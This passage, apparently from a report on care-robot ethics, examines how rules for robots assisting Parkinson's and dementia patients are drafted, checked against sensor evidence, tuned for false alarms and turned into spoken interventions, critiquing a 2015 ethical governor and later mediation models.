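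1. *Choose the principles.* The group picks those that matter for this robot and its setting. For the dressing robot, they include autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
2. *Connect them to what the robot can do.* "Autonomy" is too abstract to program, so the group chooses a proxy, a concrete stand-in such as following the user's instructions. The robot can recognise speech and control the curtains. This gives a preliminary rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them.
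3. *Look for concerns.* Opening the curtains while the user is getting dressed could expose them to people outside, so the rule threatens privacy.
4. *Find and resolve conflicts.* Autonomy favours opening the curtains and privacy favours keeping them closed. The group decides that privacy matters more here and adds an exception. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.
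5. *Label the rule and check it again.* The group records which principles the new version helps or harms. It protects privacy but reduces autonomy, and a refusal could upset the user. The rule therefore goes back to stage 3 and gains another exception: if the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all.

The group repeats stages 3 to 5 until another round would not usefully increase its confidence. Townsend and colleagues do not expect the list of exceptions to be complete. They note that it still lacks one for a user who wants the curtains open at night with the lights off, when nobody could see in.

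This method would probably have exposed the problem with the duty to stay, because at stage 3 someone would have asked how the rule affects the patient's autonomy. The labels would also have shown later readers which principle had been outweighed, information that the 2015 origin field doesn't provide.

The final curtain rule is still open to objection because it rewards distress. The robot refuses a user who calmly asks for the curtains to be open, but opens them for one who becomes highly distressed. This also gives little weight to a calm adult's decision about their own privacy. The robot could instead warn the user that people might see in and ask whether to go ahead. "Undressed" and "highly distressed" are also as vague as the wording of many guidelines, and someone will have to define them before the robot can use the rule.

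Townsend and colleagues presented the method as a proof of concept and acknowledged that participants might disagree. They thought a disagreement was worth recording even if nobody could resolve it. But the robot still has to open the curtains or leave them closed, so someone needs the authority to decide.

Proxies can also fail. Calinescu and colleagues applied the method to their meal-reminder robot, which also calls for emergency support when it finds the user on the floor. To respect autonomy, their first rule prohibited the call if the user did not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule would have stopped the robot from calling for help. The repaired rule prohibits the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent. To follow it, the robot needed a new capability to check whether the user could respond, for instance by asking "Are you okay?"

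In Stage 2, the robot's capabilities therefore limit the rules, and a rule can also show that the robot needs another capability. If no combination of rules and capabilities is workable, Calinescu and colleagues argue that the developers should cancel the project. Shim and Arkin limited their rules to what their robot could detect, which makes it easy to miss a capability that the robot needs but lacks.

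### Asking the public

A group of stakeholders is small and may not represent the people who will live with the robot, so developers can also survey the public about what a robot should do. In one online survey, 223 people in the United States considered a patient called Annie who refuses her medicine. They judged twelve actions the robot could take, from accepting her decision to restraining her and giving her the medicine by force. The condition she risked by refusing ranged from mildly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia.

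For about half of the combinations of action and condition, more than 75% of the respondents agreed. The researchers derived five rules:

- The robot should always repeat its request.
- It should never restrain a patient.
- It should always take some action if the patient risks acute schizophrenia.
- It should record the refusal and inform a doctor or a trusted person if the condition is severe.
- It should never restrict the patient's autonomy if the condition is one of the less severe ones.

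A survey like this is cheap and quick, and it produces rules about actions that the robot can perform. It can also reveal disagreement that a small group would miss. For example, respondents disagreed about whether to tell other people if the condition was mild.

But popular opinion doesn't determine what a patient is entitled to. Few of the respondents worked in health care, and they were judging a hypothetical patient. "Always repeat the request" has no limit, so a robot that followed it literally could keep reminding Annie all day. A competent adult's right to refuse medicine also doesn't depend on whether three-quarters of respondents approve. Surveys are better suited to matters that the law and clinical ethics leave open, such as how frequent reminders can be before they become annoying, though even then the patient's own answer should replace the average.

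### Drafting and repairing rules with language models

Language models can help write the rules. Among methods for validating and refining rules, Calinescu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Nick Feng and others on using language models to put norms into practice. They also describe a 2025 tool by Alex Kleijwegt and others that uses a language model to help people understand and fix faulty rules. Formal checking software first finds a fault, then the language model helps people resolve it, and the stakeholders remain involved in the decision.

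This division of labour makes sense because a fault usually has several possible repairs. For example, the rule that left an unconscious person on the floor could be repaired by checking whether the person is responsive, or by deleting the assent condition so that the robot calls for help after every fall. Both would get help to an unconscious person, but the second would take away a conscious person's right to refuse. A language model could suggest either repair, and a logical check for this one fault would accept both. The choice depends on how much weight to give autonomy, and the people responsible for the robot have to make it.

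A related risk is that a language model drafting rules from the substance-abuse manual's list of anger signs could easily produce the same prohibitions as Shim and Arkin, with neat formulas and a plausible description. A clinician should therefore compare each draft with the original passage and check whom the passage addresses and which patients it concerns.

### Guidance that sets a level of help

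Some clinical guidance doesn't fit the form of an obligation or a prohibition on the patient at all. Wilson and colleagues built a small humanoid robot that helps a person sort pills onto a grid by time of day. They based it on the Performance Assessment of Self-Care Skills, a manual for occupational therapists that ranks nine types of assistance. Therapists should give the least help that allows the patient to continue. The robot uses the first four levels, plus a level 0 that Wilson and colleagues added:

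| Level | What the robot does | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Briefly shows that it is paying attention | The sorting is going well |
| 1 | Encourages the person or confirms a correction | The person hesitates or fixes a mistake |
| 2 | Indicates that there may be a mistake, without saying where | A pill is in the wrong place |
| 3 | Repeats the instruction for that medicine | The hint was not enough |
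| 4 | Points to the misplaced pill | The instruction was not enough |

The higher levels require more physical help, which the robot could not give. At level 0, the robot responds only some of the time so that the person doesn't come to depend on its approval.

Let n be the lowest level of help that is enough for this person at this moment, and let h be the level the robot gives. The guidance then obliges the robot to make h at least n and prohibits it from making h greater than n. The robot does not know n in advance, so it starts low and gives more help if the mistake remains. The person has no duty to sort correctly, so a misplaced pill is a reason to help, not a violation.

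This is a much better model for therapy than the 2015 prohibitions. It would also suit the quiet patient, because the robot could begin by looking attentive and ask a direct question only if the silence continued.

The evidence for the pill-sorting robot is limited, however. Eleven students used it to sort sweets and were told to be slow at times and to misplace pills. All of them finished, and their average agreement that they had felt responsible for the task was 4.91 out of 5. But they were not patients, and their mistakes were deliberate, so the test doesn't show whether the hints would help someone who was really confused. Earlier, four occupational therapists had watched a video of two people doing the task. They thought it was simpler than sorting at home, where there would be more medicines and distractions, and they asked for more attention to safety.

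Minimal help can be dangerous when the mistake involves a real drug. A level 2 hint leaves the person to find the misplaced pill, and they might give up and take the box away. The robot therefore also needs a firm rule, such as an obligation to alert a caregiver if the session ends with a pill in the wrong place.

### What a robot could check in dementia care

Ware and colleagues wrote their recommendations for managers and health professionals. The table separates the parts a robot or its software could check from those that need a person's judgement.

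| Recommendation | What a robot could check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure the person agrees to take part | A spoken yes or no, or a consent form on file | Whether the person understands the choice |
| Treat withdrawal as refusal | The person says "stop" or leaves | Whether a grimace means refusal, pain or something else |
| Choose suitable participants | A score on a cognitive test | Whether the person would enjoy the robot or find it upsetting |
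| Present the robot without treating adults like children | Its own script does not use the word "toy" | Whether the tone is respectful |
| Use humour when the robot malfunctions | A slow response or a low battery | Whether a joke would reassure this person |
| Train the staff | A training record for the operator | Whether the operator is ready |
| Inform the family | A dated note of the conversation | Whether staff dealt with the family's worries |

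The middle column contains mostly records, numbers and obvious events. These are useful, but a robot could find nothing wrong with any of them while a session was going badly. The test score required of participants, for example, could depend on the activity. One neuropsychologist wanted memory workshop participants to score above 20 on a common 30-point cognitive test, but was less strict for gentle gymnastics. The professionals had no single rule for choosing participants and relied on what they knew of each person.

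Honesty about what the robot is can also be checked only in part. The professionals agreed that staff should explain what the robot is, and an engineer could easily write a rule obliging the robot to introduce itself as a machine. But some thought that constant reminders would spoil the benefit for a person who enjoyed talking to a robot seal as if it were alive. How often to repeat the explanation depends on whether the person is playing along or has been misled.

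The robot could stop by itself at the clear signs of withdrawal and leave the others to staff. This works only if a member of staff is there to notice them. The professionals stressed the need for human supervision, and one psychologist said that her team never left a patient with dementia alone with the robot. An engineer could turn that practice into a rule that the robot must not start or continue a session unless a member of staff is in the room, which is fairly easy to test.

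## From sensor readings to conditions that are true or false

A rule that staff must be in the room works only if a program can determine from a camera image or a badge reading whether the statement "staff are in the room" is true or false. The 2015 governor requires twelve pieces of evidence, which are true-or-false statements about the situation that software computes from sensor data or patient records. The rules are short, and most of the hard decisions are in the programs that compute the evidence, so a therapist reading the rules will not find them.

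### The yelling rule, step by step

Shim and Arkin could have counted any voice above a fixed loudness as yelling. Their design instead compares each patient with that patient's own usual voice:

1. A microphone picks up the patient's voice. During the first few minutes of the session, the software works out its average level in decibels. This is the baseline, α.
2. The engineers choose a margin, τ_voice. When the voice rises above α + τ_voice, the software sets `PatientVoiceOverThreshold` to true.
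3. The engineers also choose a minimum time, τ_time. When the voice has stayed above the limit for longer than this, the software sets `YellingOverTimeThreshold` to true.
4. The software writes both values to the "evidence blackboard", a shared memory.
5. The part of the governor that applies the rules reads the blackboard. If both values are true, the yelling rule fires.

Shim and Arkin left the margin and the minimum time to be set by experiment. The table uses invented values: a baseline of 58 decibels, a margin of 12 decibels and a minimum time of three seconds. The limit is therefore 70 decibels.

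| Time | Voice level | Time above 70 dB | Voice over threshold | Yelling over time threshold | Rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:00 | 61 dB | 0 s | False | False | No |
| 10:14:02 | 74 dB | 1 s | True | False | No |
| 10:14:05 | 76 dB | 4 s | True | True | Yes |
| 10:14:07 | 63 dB | 0 s | False | False | No |

A personal baseline suits this disease because a fixed limit of 70 decibels could miss real shouting by a patient who normally speaks at 50. The baseline also accounts for the distance to the microphone, but only while the patient sits still. Halving that distance adds about six decibels in open air, so a patient who leans forward to look at a pill could use up half the margin without speaking any louder.

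The first few minutes are a poor time to measure the baseline, though, because patients tend to hold back when therapy begins, as Shim and Arkin observe. If a patient murmurs at first, the baseline will be low, and the robot may count their relaxed voice half an hour later as yelling. A patient who arrives angry can shout undetected because the baseline will be high. Averaging over several earlier sessions would reduce both errors.

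The blackboard lets engineers replace a sensor without changing the rules, as long as the new program writes the same statement. But it also loses information, since a voice at 71 decibels and one at 95 are both recorded as "true", with no record of how sure the software was.

The governor also has no value for "unknown". Shim and Arkin treat missing audio input as a sign that the patient is silent, so if the microphone comes unplugged, the robot may conclude that the patient has withdrawn. Fornara and colleagues' software treats a missing fact as unknown. The governor needs something similar, or at least a regular check that each sensor is working.

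### Backchannels and shifts in posture

Listeners often say "uh-huh" or "I see" while the other person is still talking. These responses, called backchannels, show attention, so a robot that treated them as interruptions would scold patients who were listening. The second statement in the interrupting rule excludes them. If the caregiver is explaining where the white pills go and the patient says "uh-huh", the statement that their speech overlaps is true but the second statement is false, so the rule does not fire. If the patient says "No, that's wrong", both statements are true and the rule fires.

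The software can detect an overlap with little more than two microphones and a clock. To detect a backchannel such as "I see", it must recognise a short, often quiet response while somebody else is speaking. If it misrecognises the response, it classifies an attentive patient as interrupting.

The overlap test can also identify the wrong person as the interrupter. According to *Intra-individual Variations in Voice Variables Among Individuals With and Without Parkinson's Disease*, patients reported that listeners often spoke over them or did not wait for an answer. If a caregiver asks a question, waits two seconds and resumes speaking just as the patient begins to reply, the patient has spoken before the end of the caregiver's turn, which is Shim and Arkin's definition of an interruption. A fairer test would ignore overlaps that begin within several seconds of a question to the patient.

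For the stay-seated rule, a pressure sensor in the seat detects whether someone is sitting. A patient who shifts position may take enough weight off the sensor that the chair registers as empty, so the rule also requires the absence to last longer than a set time. *Catering to patients with Parkinson's disease* lists tremor and involuntary movement among the most prominent symptoms, so such shifts could be frequent.

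The time threshold delays the robot's response. If the limit were 15 seconds, for example, a patient walking at one metre per second would be 15 metres away before the rule fired, probably out of the room. Shim and Arkin mention a camera as another way to follow the patient's position. If a camera had to confirm that the chair was empty, the engineers could shorten the limit without adding many false alarms, provided the two sensors rarely gave the same false reading at once.

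### How many alarms are right

A detector that sounds accurate can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Here is an example with invented numbers. Divide the sessions into one-minute windows and suppose that 2% of them contain yelling. The detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 windows, this gives:

| | Yelling | No yelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
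| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are right, or about 27%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of yelling once there has been an alarm:

P(yelling | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27

Windows without yelling outnumber windows with yelling by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on the windows without yelling produces more alarms than the real yelling does. A 60-minute session would have about three false alarms and one correct one. A session with a patient who never yells would still have about three false alarms.

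A longer minimum time would filter out brief laughs, coughs and raised voices. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it cuts the wrongly flagged windows to 1% but also cuts the share of yelling caught to 70%.

| | Shorter minimum time | Longer minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling windows caught | 90% | 70% |
| Other windows wrongly flagged | 5% | 1% |
| Alarms that are right | 27% | 59% |
| False alarms per 60-minute session | 2.9 | 0.6 |
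| Yelling windows missed in ten sessions | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The minimum time also delays correct alarms. If it is eight seconds, the robot cannot react until the patient has been shouting for eight seconds. If the timer restarts whenever the voice drops, a patient who shouts in five-second bursts will never trigger the alarm.

The better setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that an alarm is right, M the harm of staying silent during real yelling, and F the harm of intervening when nobody has yelled. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. When p is 27%, M has to be at least 2.7 times F, which seems unlikely for yelling. The caregiver is at the same table and can hear the shouting without a robot, while a calm patient who is asked to calm down has good reason to feel insulted. The longer time is therefore the better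 choice. For the safety rule, M may be an injury, so many more false alarms would be tolerable.

Frequent false alarms also make people pay less attention to later alarms. This happens in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions. Doctors override many of these warnings, and the habit makes it easier to dismiss one that matters. The problem is worse for a robot mediator because it uses the same voice for everything. A caregiver who has heard three mistaken remarks about yelling within an hour may ignore the fourth, even if it is about safety. False alarms from the yelling detector can therefore make the safety rule less effective, even though the two rely on different evidence.

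### A quiet voice as a symptom

Better microphones would prevent some of these mistakes, but they would help much less with the rule against being too quiet. The disease can make a willing patient quiet, so even an accurate sensor reading can lead to the wrong conclusion.

Weakened speech is common in this disease, although estimates vary with what researchers count:

- *Disorders of the Basal Ganglia and Cerebellum*, a review, reports that up to 90% of patients eventually develop speech symptoms. Reduced loudness is among the features that researchers describe most often.
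- *Intra-individual Variations* gives a range of 70% to 90% for voice changes.
- *Catering to patients with Parkinson's disease* gives a lower range, 40% to 70%, for motor speech disorder.

Even the lowest figure is far too high for a designer to treat soft speech as an exception. Soft speech can also affect early-stage patients, for whom the 2015 robot was meant. *Single Word Intelligibility of Individuals with Parkinson's Disease in Noise* notes that reduced loudness is often the first speech sign that people notice.

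The disease can set off the quiet rule in two ways. The patient may be talking too softly to pass the loudness threshold, so `PatientVoiceUnderThreshold` stays true throughout. Setting this threshold from the patient's own baseline would help. The patient may also be silent for long stretches because it takes time to find words and form ideas. One study found that patients spoke 60% less than healthy peers (*Study*, Parkinson's News Today). A loudness baseline doesn't help with these silences, so the engineers would also need to know how long they usually last.

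Illness and withdrawal can't always be separated, because speaking with a weak voice is tiring and discouraging. In the same study, people who rated their voice problems as more serious tended to talk less. In *Conversation Barriers and Strategies Used by People With Parkinson's and Their Partners*, every interviewee described speech changes, including softer volume, as an obstacle to conversation. The robot may correctly detect that a silent patient has stopped taking part but wrongly infer reluctance when the patient needs more time or a quieter room.

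Some of these errors also affect the same people repeatedly. A cough near the microphone could cause an error for anyone, but a patient with a very soft voice would set off the quiet rule in every session. An average error rate across all patients would hide this, so engineers should report the rate for each patient.

The yelling rule also conflicts with treatment. According to *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns*, many people with Parkinson's disease feel that they are shouting when they speak at normal volume, and the standard speech therapy trains them to speak louder. Watts (2016), in *A retrospective study of long-term treatment outcomes for reduced vocal intensity*, examined the files of 78 patients who had gone through an intensive programme of this kind. Suppose one of them starts a session softly, then remembers the training and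 speaks up. If the patient's voice stays above the margin for long enough, the robot will ask them to calm down even though they are speaking as their therapist taught them.

### A robot tested with patients

Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz (2019), in *Challenges in Designing a Fully Autonomous Socially Assistive Robot*, tested a pill-sorting robot meant to work without an operator. They tested it first with twenty students, half of whom used an on-screen version, and then with ten people who had early to moderate Parkinson's disease.

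The robot used its cameras to count the pills of each colour in each square of the grid and to track whether the person was looking at it. Its speech recogniser recognised only a small set of words, such as the days of the week, "help", "done" and question words. It could put anything else in an "unknown word" category, which made false matches much less likely. This is a sensible way to get evidence from difficult speech, and engineers could build a backchannel detector the same way, from a short list of common responses.

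The robot also inferred that the person was hesitating if nothing changed on the grid for four seconds, and it included each hesitation in its count of recent errors. Slow movement is a defining symptom of Parkinson's disease, so four seconds without a new pill may not be a sign of confusion.

The students rated the robot 3.67 out of 5 on average across 19 questions, and the patients rated it 2.60. The gap was wider on whether its help was correct, which the students rated 4.30 and the patients 2.4. Wilson and colleagues did not compare the groups statistically because the set-ups differed. For example, the students had to remember a schedule of events, while the patients had it in writing. Technical faults stopped a fifth of each group from finishing (four of the 20 students and two of the ten patients), so breakdowns alone are unlikely to explain the patients' lower ratings.

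The robot did not reliably detect when a patient's gaze moved, so the team let a researcher in the control room send the signal by hand. The robot was therefore not fully autonomous in the test with patients. The unreliable gaze detection also matters for the 2015 governor, because Shim and Arkin suggested using gaze and posture to confirm that a quiet patient had withdrawn.

Seven of the ten patients wanted more instruction or help. Wilson and colleagues thought the robot had often underestimated how much people needed, partly because they had designed it to help as little as possible. This had worked with the students, who rarely needed much help. Several patients complained that the robot's own speech was too fast or unclear. The patients' low ratings are good evidence that settings which work for students may not work for patients. They are not evidence that speech recognition failed,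 because Wilson and colleagues did not report how accurately the robot recognised what patients said.

### Speech and face recognition by 2026

Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that used over 400 hours of recordings from more than 500 people with speech disabilities. The measure was word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. For speakers with Parkinson's disease, a public recogniser without special training had a rate of 17.09%, while the five best entries averaged 10.06%.

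Results varied widely between speakers. For the winning entry, the average error rate over individual Parkinson's speakers was 9.61%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Because the standard deviation is larger than the average, a minority of speakers must have had much higher error rates. The error rate can also understate the effect of a single mistake. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a recogniser turned "how do you spell exercise" into "how do you feel exercise", so the question was lost although only one word in five was wrong. A one-word error could also make the recogniser report a swear word that the patient never said.

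Most of the contest's systems also tended to leave out hesitations and false starts. This makes a transcript easier to read, but a recogniser that does this might also drop an "uh-huh". The governor would then have an overlap with no transcribed words, and the engineers would have to decide in advance whether that counts as an interruption.

Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) described a company team's entry to the next contest in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*. They measured wrong characters instead of wrong words, so their figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. For 11 speakers with Parkinson's disease, their specially trained system got 4.76% of characters wrong, against 8.00% for a standard recogniser, but with so few speakers the ranges of uncertainty overlap. For the speakers hardest to understand, across all the conditions in the study, training reduced the error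 on new sentences from about 52% to 31%. That is a large gain, but a foul-word detector would still be unreliable with about a third of characters wrong.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. The live version ran on ordinary processors with a combined typical delay of about 0.9 seconds, which is short compared with the governor's time thresholds. But the recordings were all responses to prompts, such as commands, read sentences and answers to questions. In a therapy session, two people talk over each other, and the interrupting rule depends on those moments.

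The Parkinson's specialist who reviewed the 2015 rules wanted the patient's diagnosis to play a larger part. Simply describing the patient to a modern speech model doesn't seem to achieve this. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) gave models correct or deliberately wrong clinical details about each speaker. One model did equally well with either, and another gained slightly from the correct details in only two of the test conditions. There is much better evidence for training models on recordings of impaired speech.

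Better transcription would help only the foul-word and interrupting rules, because the yelling and quiet rules use loudness and time, and the stay-seated rule uses pressure.

Faces are harder to use as evidence. According to *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease*, reduced facial expression affects up to 92% of people with Parkinson's. Software that infers emotion from facial movement therefore has little movement to analyze, and may mistake a blank face for a lack of feeling, as some caregivers do.

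Researchers have made more progress in detecting the blankness itself. One video system in that review distinguished patients from healthy people with 78.3% accuracy, slightly better than an expert's 75.9%. A later one reached 87.9%. These systems recognise a symptom of the disease, so their accuracy doesn't show whether software can tell what a patient feels. The methods also differ a good deal, according to *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia*. A care robot could still use such a detector as a safeguard. If the detector finds that a patient's face moves very little, the robot should mark any emotion read from that face as unknown and ask the patient how they feel.

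## From a broken rule to the robot's intervention

When a rule fires, the 2015 governor produces only a signal, such as g1 for yelling. Another part of the software turns the signal into words and movement. It draws on four action sets, which are short lists of things the robot can say and do:

| Action set | Rules that lead to it | What the robot can say | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Yelling, foul words, interrupting | Ask if the patient is upset, or say "Let's calm down now." | Turn its head to the patient, or make a calming hand gesture |
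| Quiet | Too quiet | Remark on the silence and ask if the patient feels bad, ask for an answer, or tell a joke | Turn its head to the patient, or make a cheering gesture |
| Stay | Stay seated | Ask the patient to come back, or to follow the robot back | Turn its head to the patient, point to the therapy place, or make another gesture |
| Safety | Safety | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." | Turn its head to the patient, or make a stopping gesture |

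Yelling, swearing and interrupting all lead to the same responses. If the caregiver puts a pill in the wrong square and the patient cuts in to point it out, the robot may tell the patient to calm down.

Every set has the robot turn its head to the patient, never to the caregiver. Shim and Arkin wanted the robot to warn both people about a danger, but it looks at the patient even when the caregiver is the one at risk.

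### How the robot chooses

The software gets from broken rules to an intervention in seven steps:

1. Collect the response outputs of all the rules that have fired.
2. Put them in an order of priority that an expert has set in advance.
3. If rules have equal priority, choose one of them at random.
4. Fetch the matching action sets in order.
5. Choose one sentence and one gesture at random from the first set. The robot speaks only one sentence at a time, so the other sets contribute no words.
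6. Add gestures from the remaining sets, as long as they don't need motors that are already in use.
7. Leave out any action that has recently failed. This filter has to run before the random choice, or the robot could pick a sentence and then have to discard it.

Shim and Arkin specify only that safety has the highest priority. The order of the other five rules also matters, because a single event can break two of them. A patient who walks out of the room also stops talking into the microphone, which may break both the stay-seated and too-quiet rules. If the two rules have equal priority, there is an even chance that the robot will ask the absent patient why they are so quiet. Ranking the stay-seated rule higher would prevent this. The too-quiet rule would still count as broken, though, because priority only determines which response the robot gives. An "unless" clause can cancel the rule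 itself.

### When a patient swears and is in danger

Shim and Arkin mention the case in which the safety and foul-words rules fire together, but they describe it only up to the point where the safety set is fetched, followed by the anger set. Readers can work out the rest from the lists.

Suppose a patient's record warns against taking two doses of a certain drug together. While sorting pills, the patient swears repeatedly and lifts a second tablet to their mouth. The signals are g6 for safety and g2 for foul words, in that order. The safety set has only one sentence, so the robot says "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." The gestures depend on the random choice:

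| Gesture chosen from the safety set | Gesture added from the anger set | What the patient sees |
|---|---|---|
| Head turn | Calming hand gesture | The robot looks at the patient and signals "calm down" |
| Stopping gesture | Head turn | The robot looks at the patient and signals "stop" |

This assumes that the two hand gestures need the same arm. If both safety gestures are equally likely, in half of these cases the robot warns of a danger while making a hand gesture meant for an angry patient. The software could avoid this by using every compatible gesture from the safety set before taking any from the anger set. The robot would then always look at the patient and signal "stop".

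The robot doesn't remark on the swearing, which is the right choice while a tablet is on its way to the patient's mouth. However, the procedure doesn't save the remark for later, so the robot returns to a broken rule only if the evidence persists or new evidence appears. The stay-seated rule can fire again once the danger has passed, because the seat is still empty. The foul-words rule needs the patient to say another foul word, so if the patient stops swearing, the robot never mentions it, which seems a good outcome although nobody designed it.

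More seriously, the robot doesn't name the danger. The signal g6 is the same for every risk in the patient's record, so the sentence can't mention the tablet. Because the patient is swearing at the same moment, the caregiver could easily think "Let's stop it now" refers to the quarrel. If the robot can speak only one sentence, it should state the most useful fact, for example "Please put down the second white tablet." The software already has this information, because it had to match the situation to a particular risk before the rule could fire.

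### What random choice costs

Suppose an inspector replays the sensor data from a session in which only the foul-words rule fired. The robot can pair either of two sentences with either of two gestures, so there are four possible interventions. If all four are equally likely, a second replay will match the first a quarter of the time.

One successful test is therefore weak evidence that the robot will behave well next time. But the lists are short enough to review in full. If jokes count as a single entry, the four sets allow 4 + 6 + 6 + 2 = 18 combinations of one sentence and one gesture, which a clinician could review in an afternoon. The jokes themselves can't be reviewed this way, because Shim and Arkin specify only that they should be "appropriate".

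Random choice also weakens the explanations that explicit rules were supposed to provide. The robot could truthfully tell a therapist that it spoke because the patient had sworn too many times, but it would have no reason to give for saying "Let's calm down now" instead of asking whether the patient was upset. Recording each random choice would let an engineer replay the session exactly, but it would not supply that reason.

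Choosing at random makes sense only if the options are interchangeable, and these aren't. Asking whether a patient is upset invites them to talk, while telling them to calm down implies that they have lost control. If a patient is silent, the robot may ask about their feelings, press for an answer or tell a joke. A joke could help a shy patient but insult one who is struggling to find a word.

Using the sentences in a fixed order would make the robot less repetitive, just as choosing them at random does. The robot could start with the gentlest sentence and use a firmer one only if the problem continued, much as the pill-sorting robot gives more help only when a hint has failed. It would then behave the same way in every replay, and a therapist would have a clinical reason for each sentence.

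### When an intervention fails

The software keeps a short-term history of the robot's interventions, including when each one happened and how well it worked. If the robot detects the same violation repeatedly after an intervention, it treats that intervention as ineffective for this patient and stops using it.

This spares the patient from hearing the same sentence repeatedly, but the lists soon run out. The safety set has one sentence and two gestures, so the robot can try two safety interventions if the filter removes whole combinations, but only one if it removes sentences. After that, it has no words left for the rule with the highest priority. A patient who ignores the first warning is in more danger than one who obeys it, so the safety set should be exempt from the filter, and the robot should call a person when a warning fails.

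The filter also handles a false alarm the same way as a sentence that doesn't work. A patient with a very soft voice may set off the too-quiet rule repeatedly. The robot asks how the patient feels, asks for an answer and tells a joke, then stops because it has no other interventions left. The history shows three failed interventions, although the fault was in the loudness threshold. It would be better to treat repeated failures as a reason to check the sensor and to ask the therapist whether the rule suits this patient.

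### The filmed interventions

In 2017 Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati published an implementation of the governor on a humanoid robot. They staged several situations that called for an intervention and filmed the robot's responses. They then showed the videos to people aged 60 or over in formal interviews and asked about the robot's actions and whether its responses were appropriate. Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes this design but doesn't report the number of participants or any findings.

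These were not the focus groups of patients and caregivers in the original plan. The project page defines the target population only by age, and most people over 60 do not have Parkinson's disease. People without the disease can judge whether a robot sounds polite, but they may not know what it is like to be told to speak up when Parkinson's has weakened your voice.

The study measured viewers' opinions of videos and no clinical outcomes, such as whether patients felt more respected or caregivers understood them better. Viewers can also approve of a sentence that would hurt the person it was meant for. Staged scenes can usefully test whether the software runs and the robot speaks on cue, but the researchers know in advance when the actor will shout, and real sessions are less predictable.

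### From broken rules to a strained relationship

The governor acts only after somebody has crossed a limit. The laboratory designed the ethical adaptor, which compares the patient's shame with the caregiver's empathy, to act earlier. Pettinati and Arkin proposed a way to calculate both in *Towards a Robot Computational Model to Preserve Dignity in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*. The calculation covers exchanges in which the patient feels shame and the caregiver has a chance to respond. The software scores several components of shame, such as ridicule or failure at an ordinary task, and combines them in a weighted sum that also accounts for how prone the patient is to shame. It scores empathy similarly. The robot makes a subtle movement when the shame so far minus the empathy goes outside set bounds. The formula came from a model of guilt that the laboratory had used to restrict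 an armed robot.

A running score lets the robot respond mildly before anyone has broken a rule. But Pettinati and Arkin left the bounds to later studies, and no instrument can confirm that a patient's shame has reached 4.2. That makes a score much harder to inspect than a rule such as the one on yelling, which an inspector can check with a sound meter.

By 2018 Pettinati and Arkin had moved to a model based on transformative mediation, a method used by human mediators. In this method, conflict is seen as a breakdown in communication that leaves each person weakened (confused or unable to cope) and alienated (unable or unwilling to understand the other). The mediator helps both people speak for themselves and listen to each other, without pushing for an agreement.

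Each of the model's six problem states calls for one of four kinds of behaviour from the robot:

| Problem | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| The caregiver is inattentive or aggressive | Encourage empathy |
| The patient withdraws or pushes the caregiver away | Uplift the patient |
| Either person shows feelings in a confusing way, or hides them | Encourage that person to reflect |
| Either person doesn't respond to the other's feelings | Reduce the mismatch |

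If several states are present, the software picks the behaviour for the most important one. It then chooses how to carry out that behaviour with a weighted roulette wheel, a random choice in which some options are more likely than others. For example, three options with weights of 2, 1 and 1 would have chances of 50%, 25% and 25%. The software adjusts the weights at each choice, so an option can become less likely but remain available, whereas the 2015 filter would remove it. One option is to do nothing.

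Under the 2015 rules, a patient who shouts has broken a prohibition, and the robot may say "Let's calm down now." In the 2018 model, a patient who shouts at the caregiver may instead have strong negative feelings and be pushing the caregiver away, so the robot tries to raise the patient's spirits. This is closer to the project's original aim because it doesn't treat the patient as the offender. However, facial masking is a problem for the model because a patient whose face can't move appears to be hiding their feelings. The robot might then keep encouraging them to reflect when they have nothing to reflect on.

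There is some evidence for simpler interventions too. Pettinati and Arkin cite an experiment in which a robot spoke up after an actor insulted a participant, and the participant then had a higher opinion of the actor. In another, a lamp that moved in response to an argument limited the hostility between married couples. Both work much like the 2015 rules, with one cue and one type of response. But the insult was scripted, so the designers avoided the harder problem of making the robot recognise an insult.

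### An experiment with an unengaged robot

Before testing a robot that intervened, the researchers studied how people argue beside one that doesn't. They recruited 31 students for a fifteen-minute discussion of a new law that allowed concealed guns on their campus. Each student had to build a single argument with a partner, who was secretly a member of the research team and always took the opposite side. One of the two would present the argument at the end, and the students believed that the presentation would determine how much both were paid. The presenter therefore had more power, as a caregiver does. The partner dismissed the student's first point and became more understanding only if the student acknowledged the partner's views.

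A small humanoid robot sat with them. It blinked, turned its head slowly and swung its arms, but these movements were unrelated to the conversation. The researchers excluded three sessions because the robot failed in one and the students in the other two recognised the partner as a member of the team. This left 14 students in each role.

Two raters, one of them an experimenter, then watched the videos and marked the segments in which the student seemed weakened or alienated. Their agreement was only moderate.

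| | Student with less power | Student with more power |
|---|---|---|
| Segments showing weakness | 40% | 49% |
| Segments showing alienation | 50% | 52% |
| Partner's warmth and involvement, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.8 |

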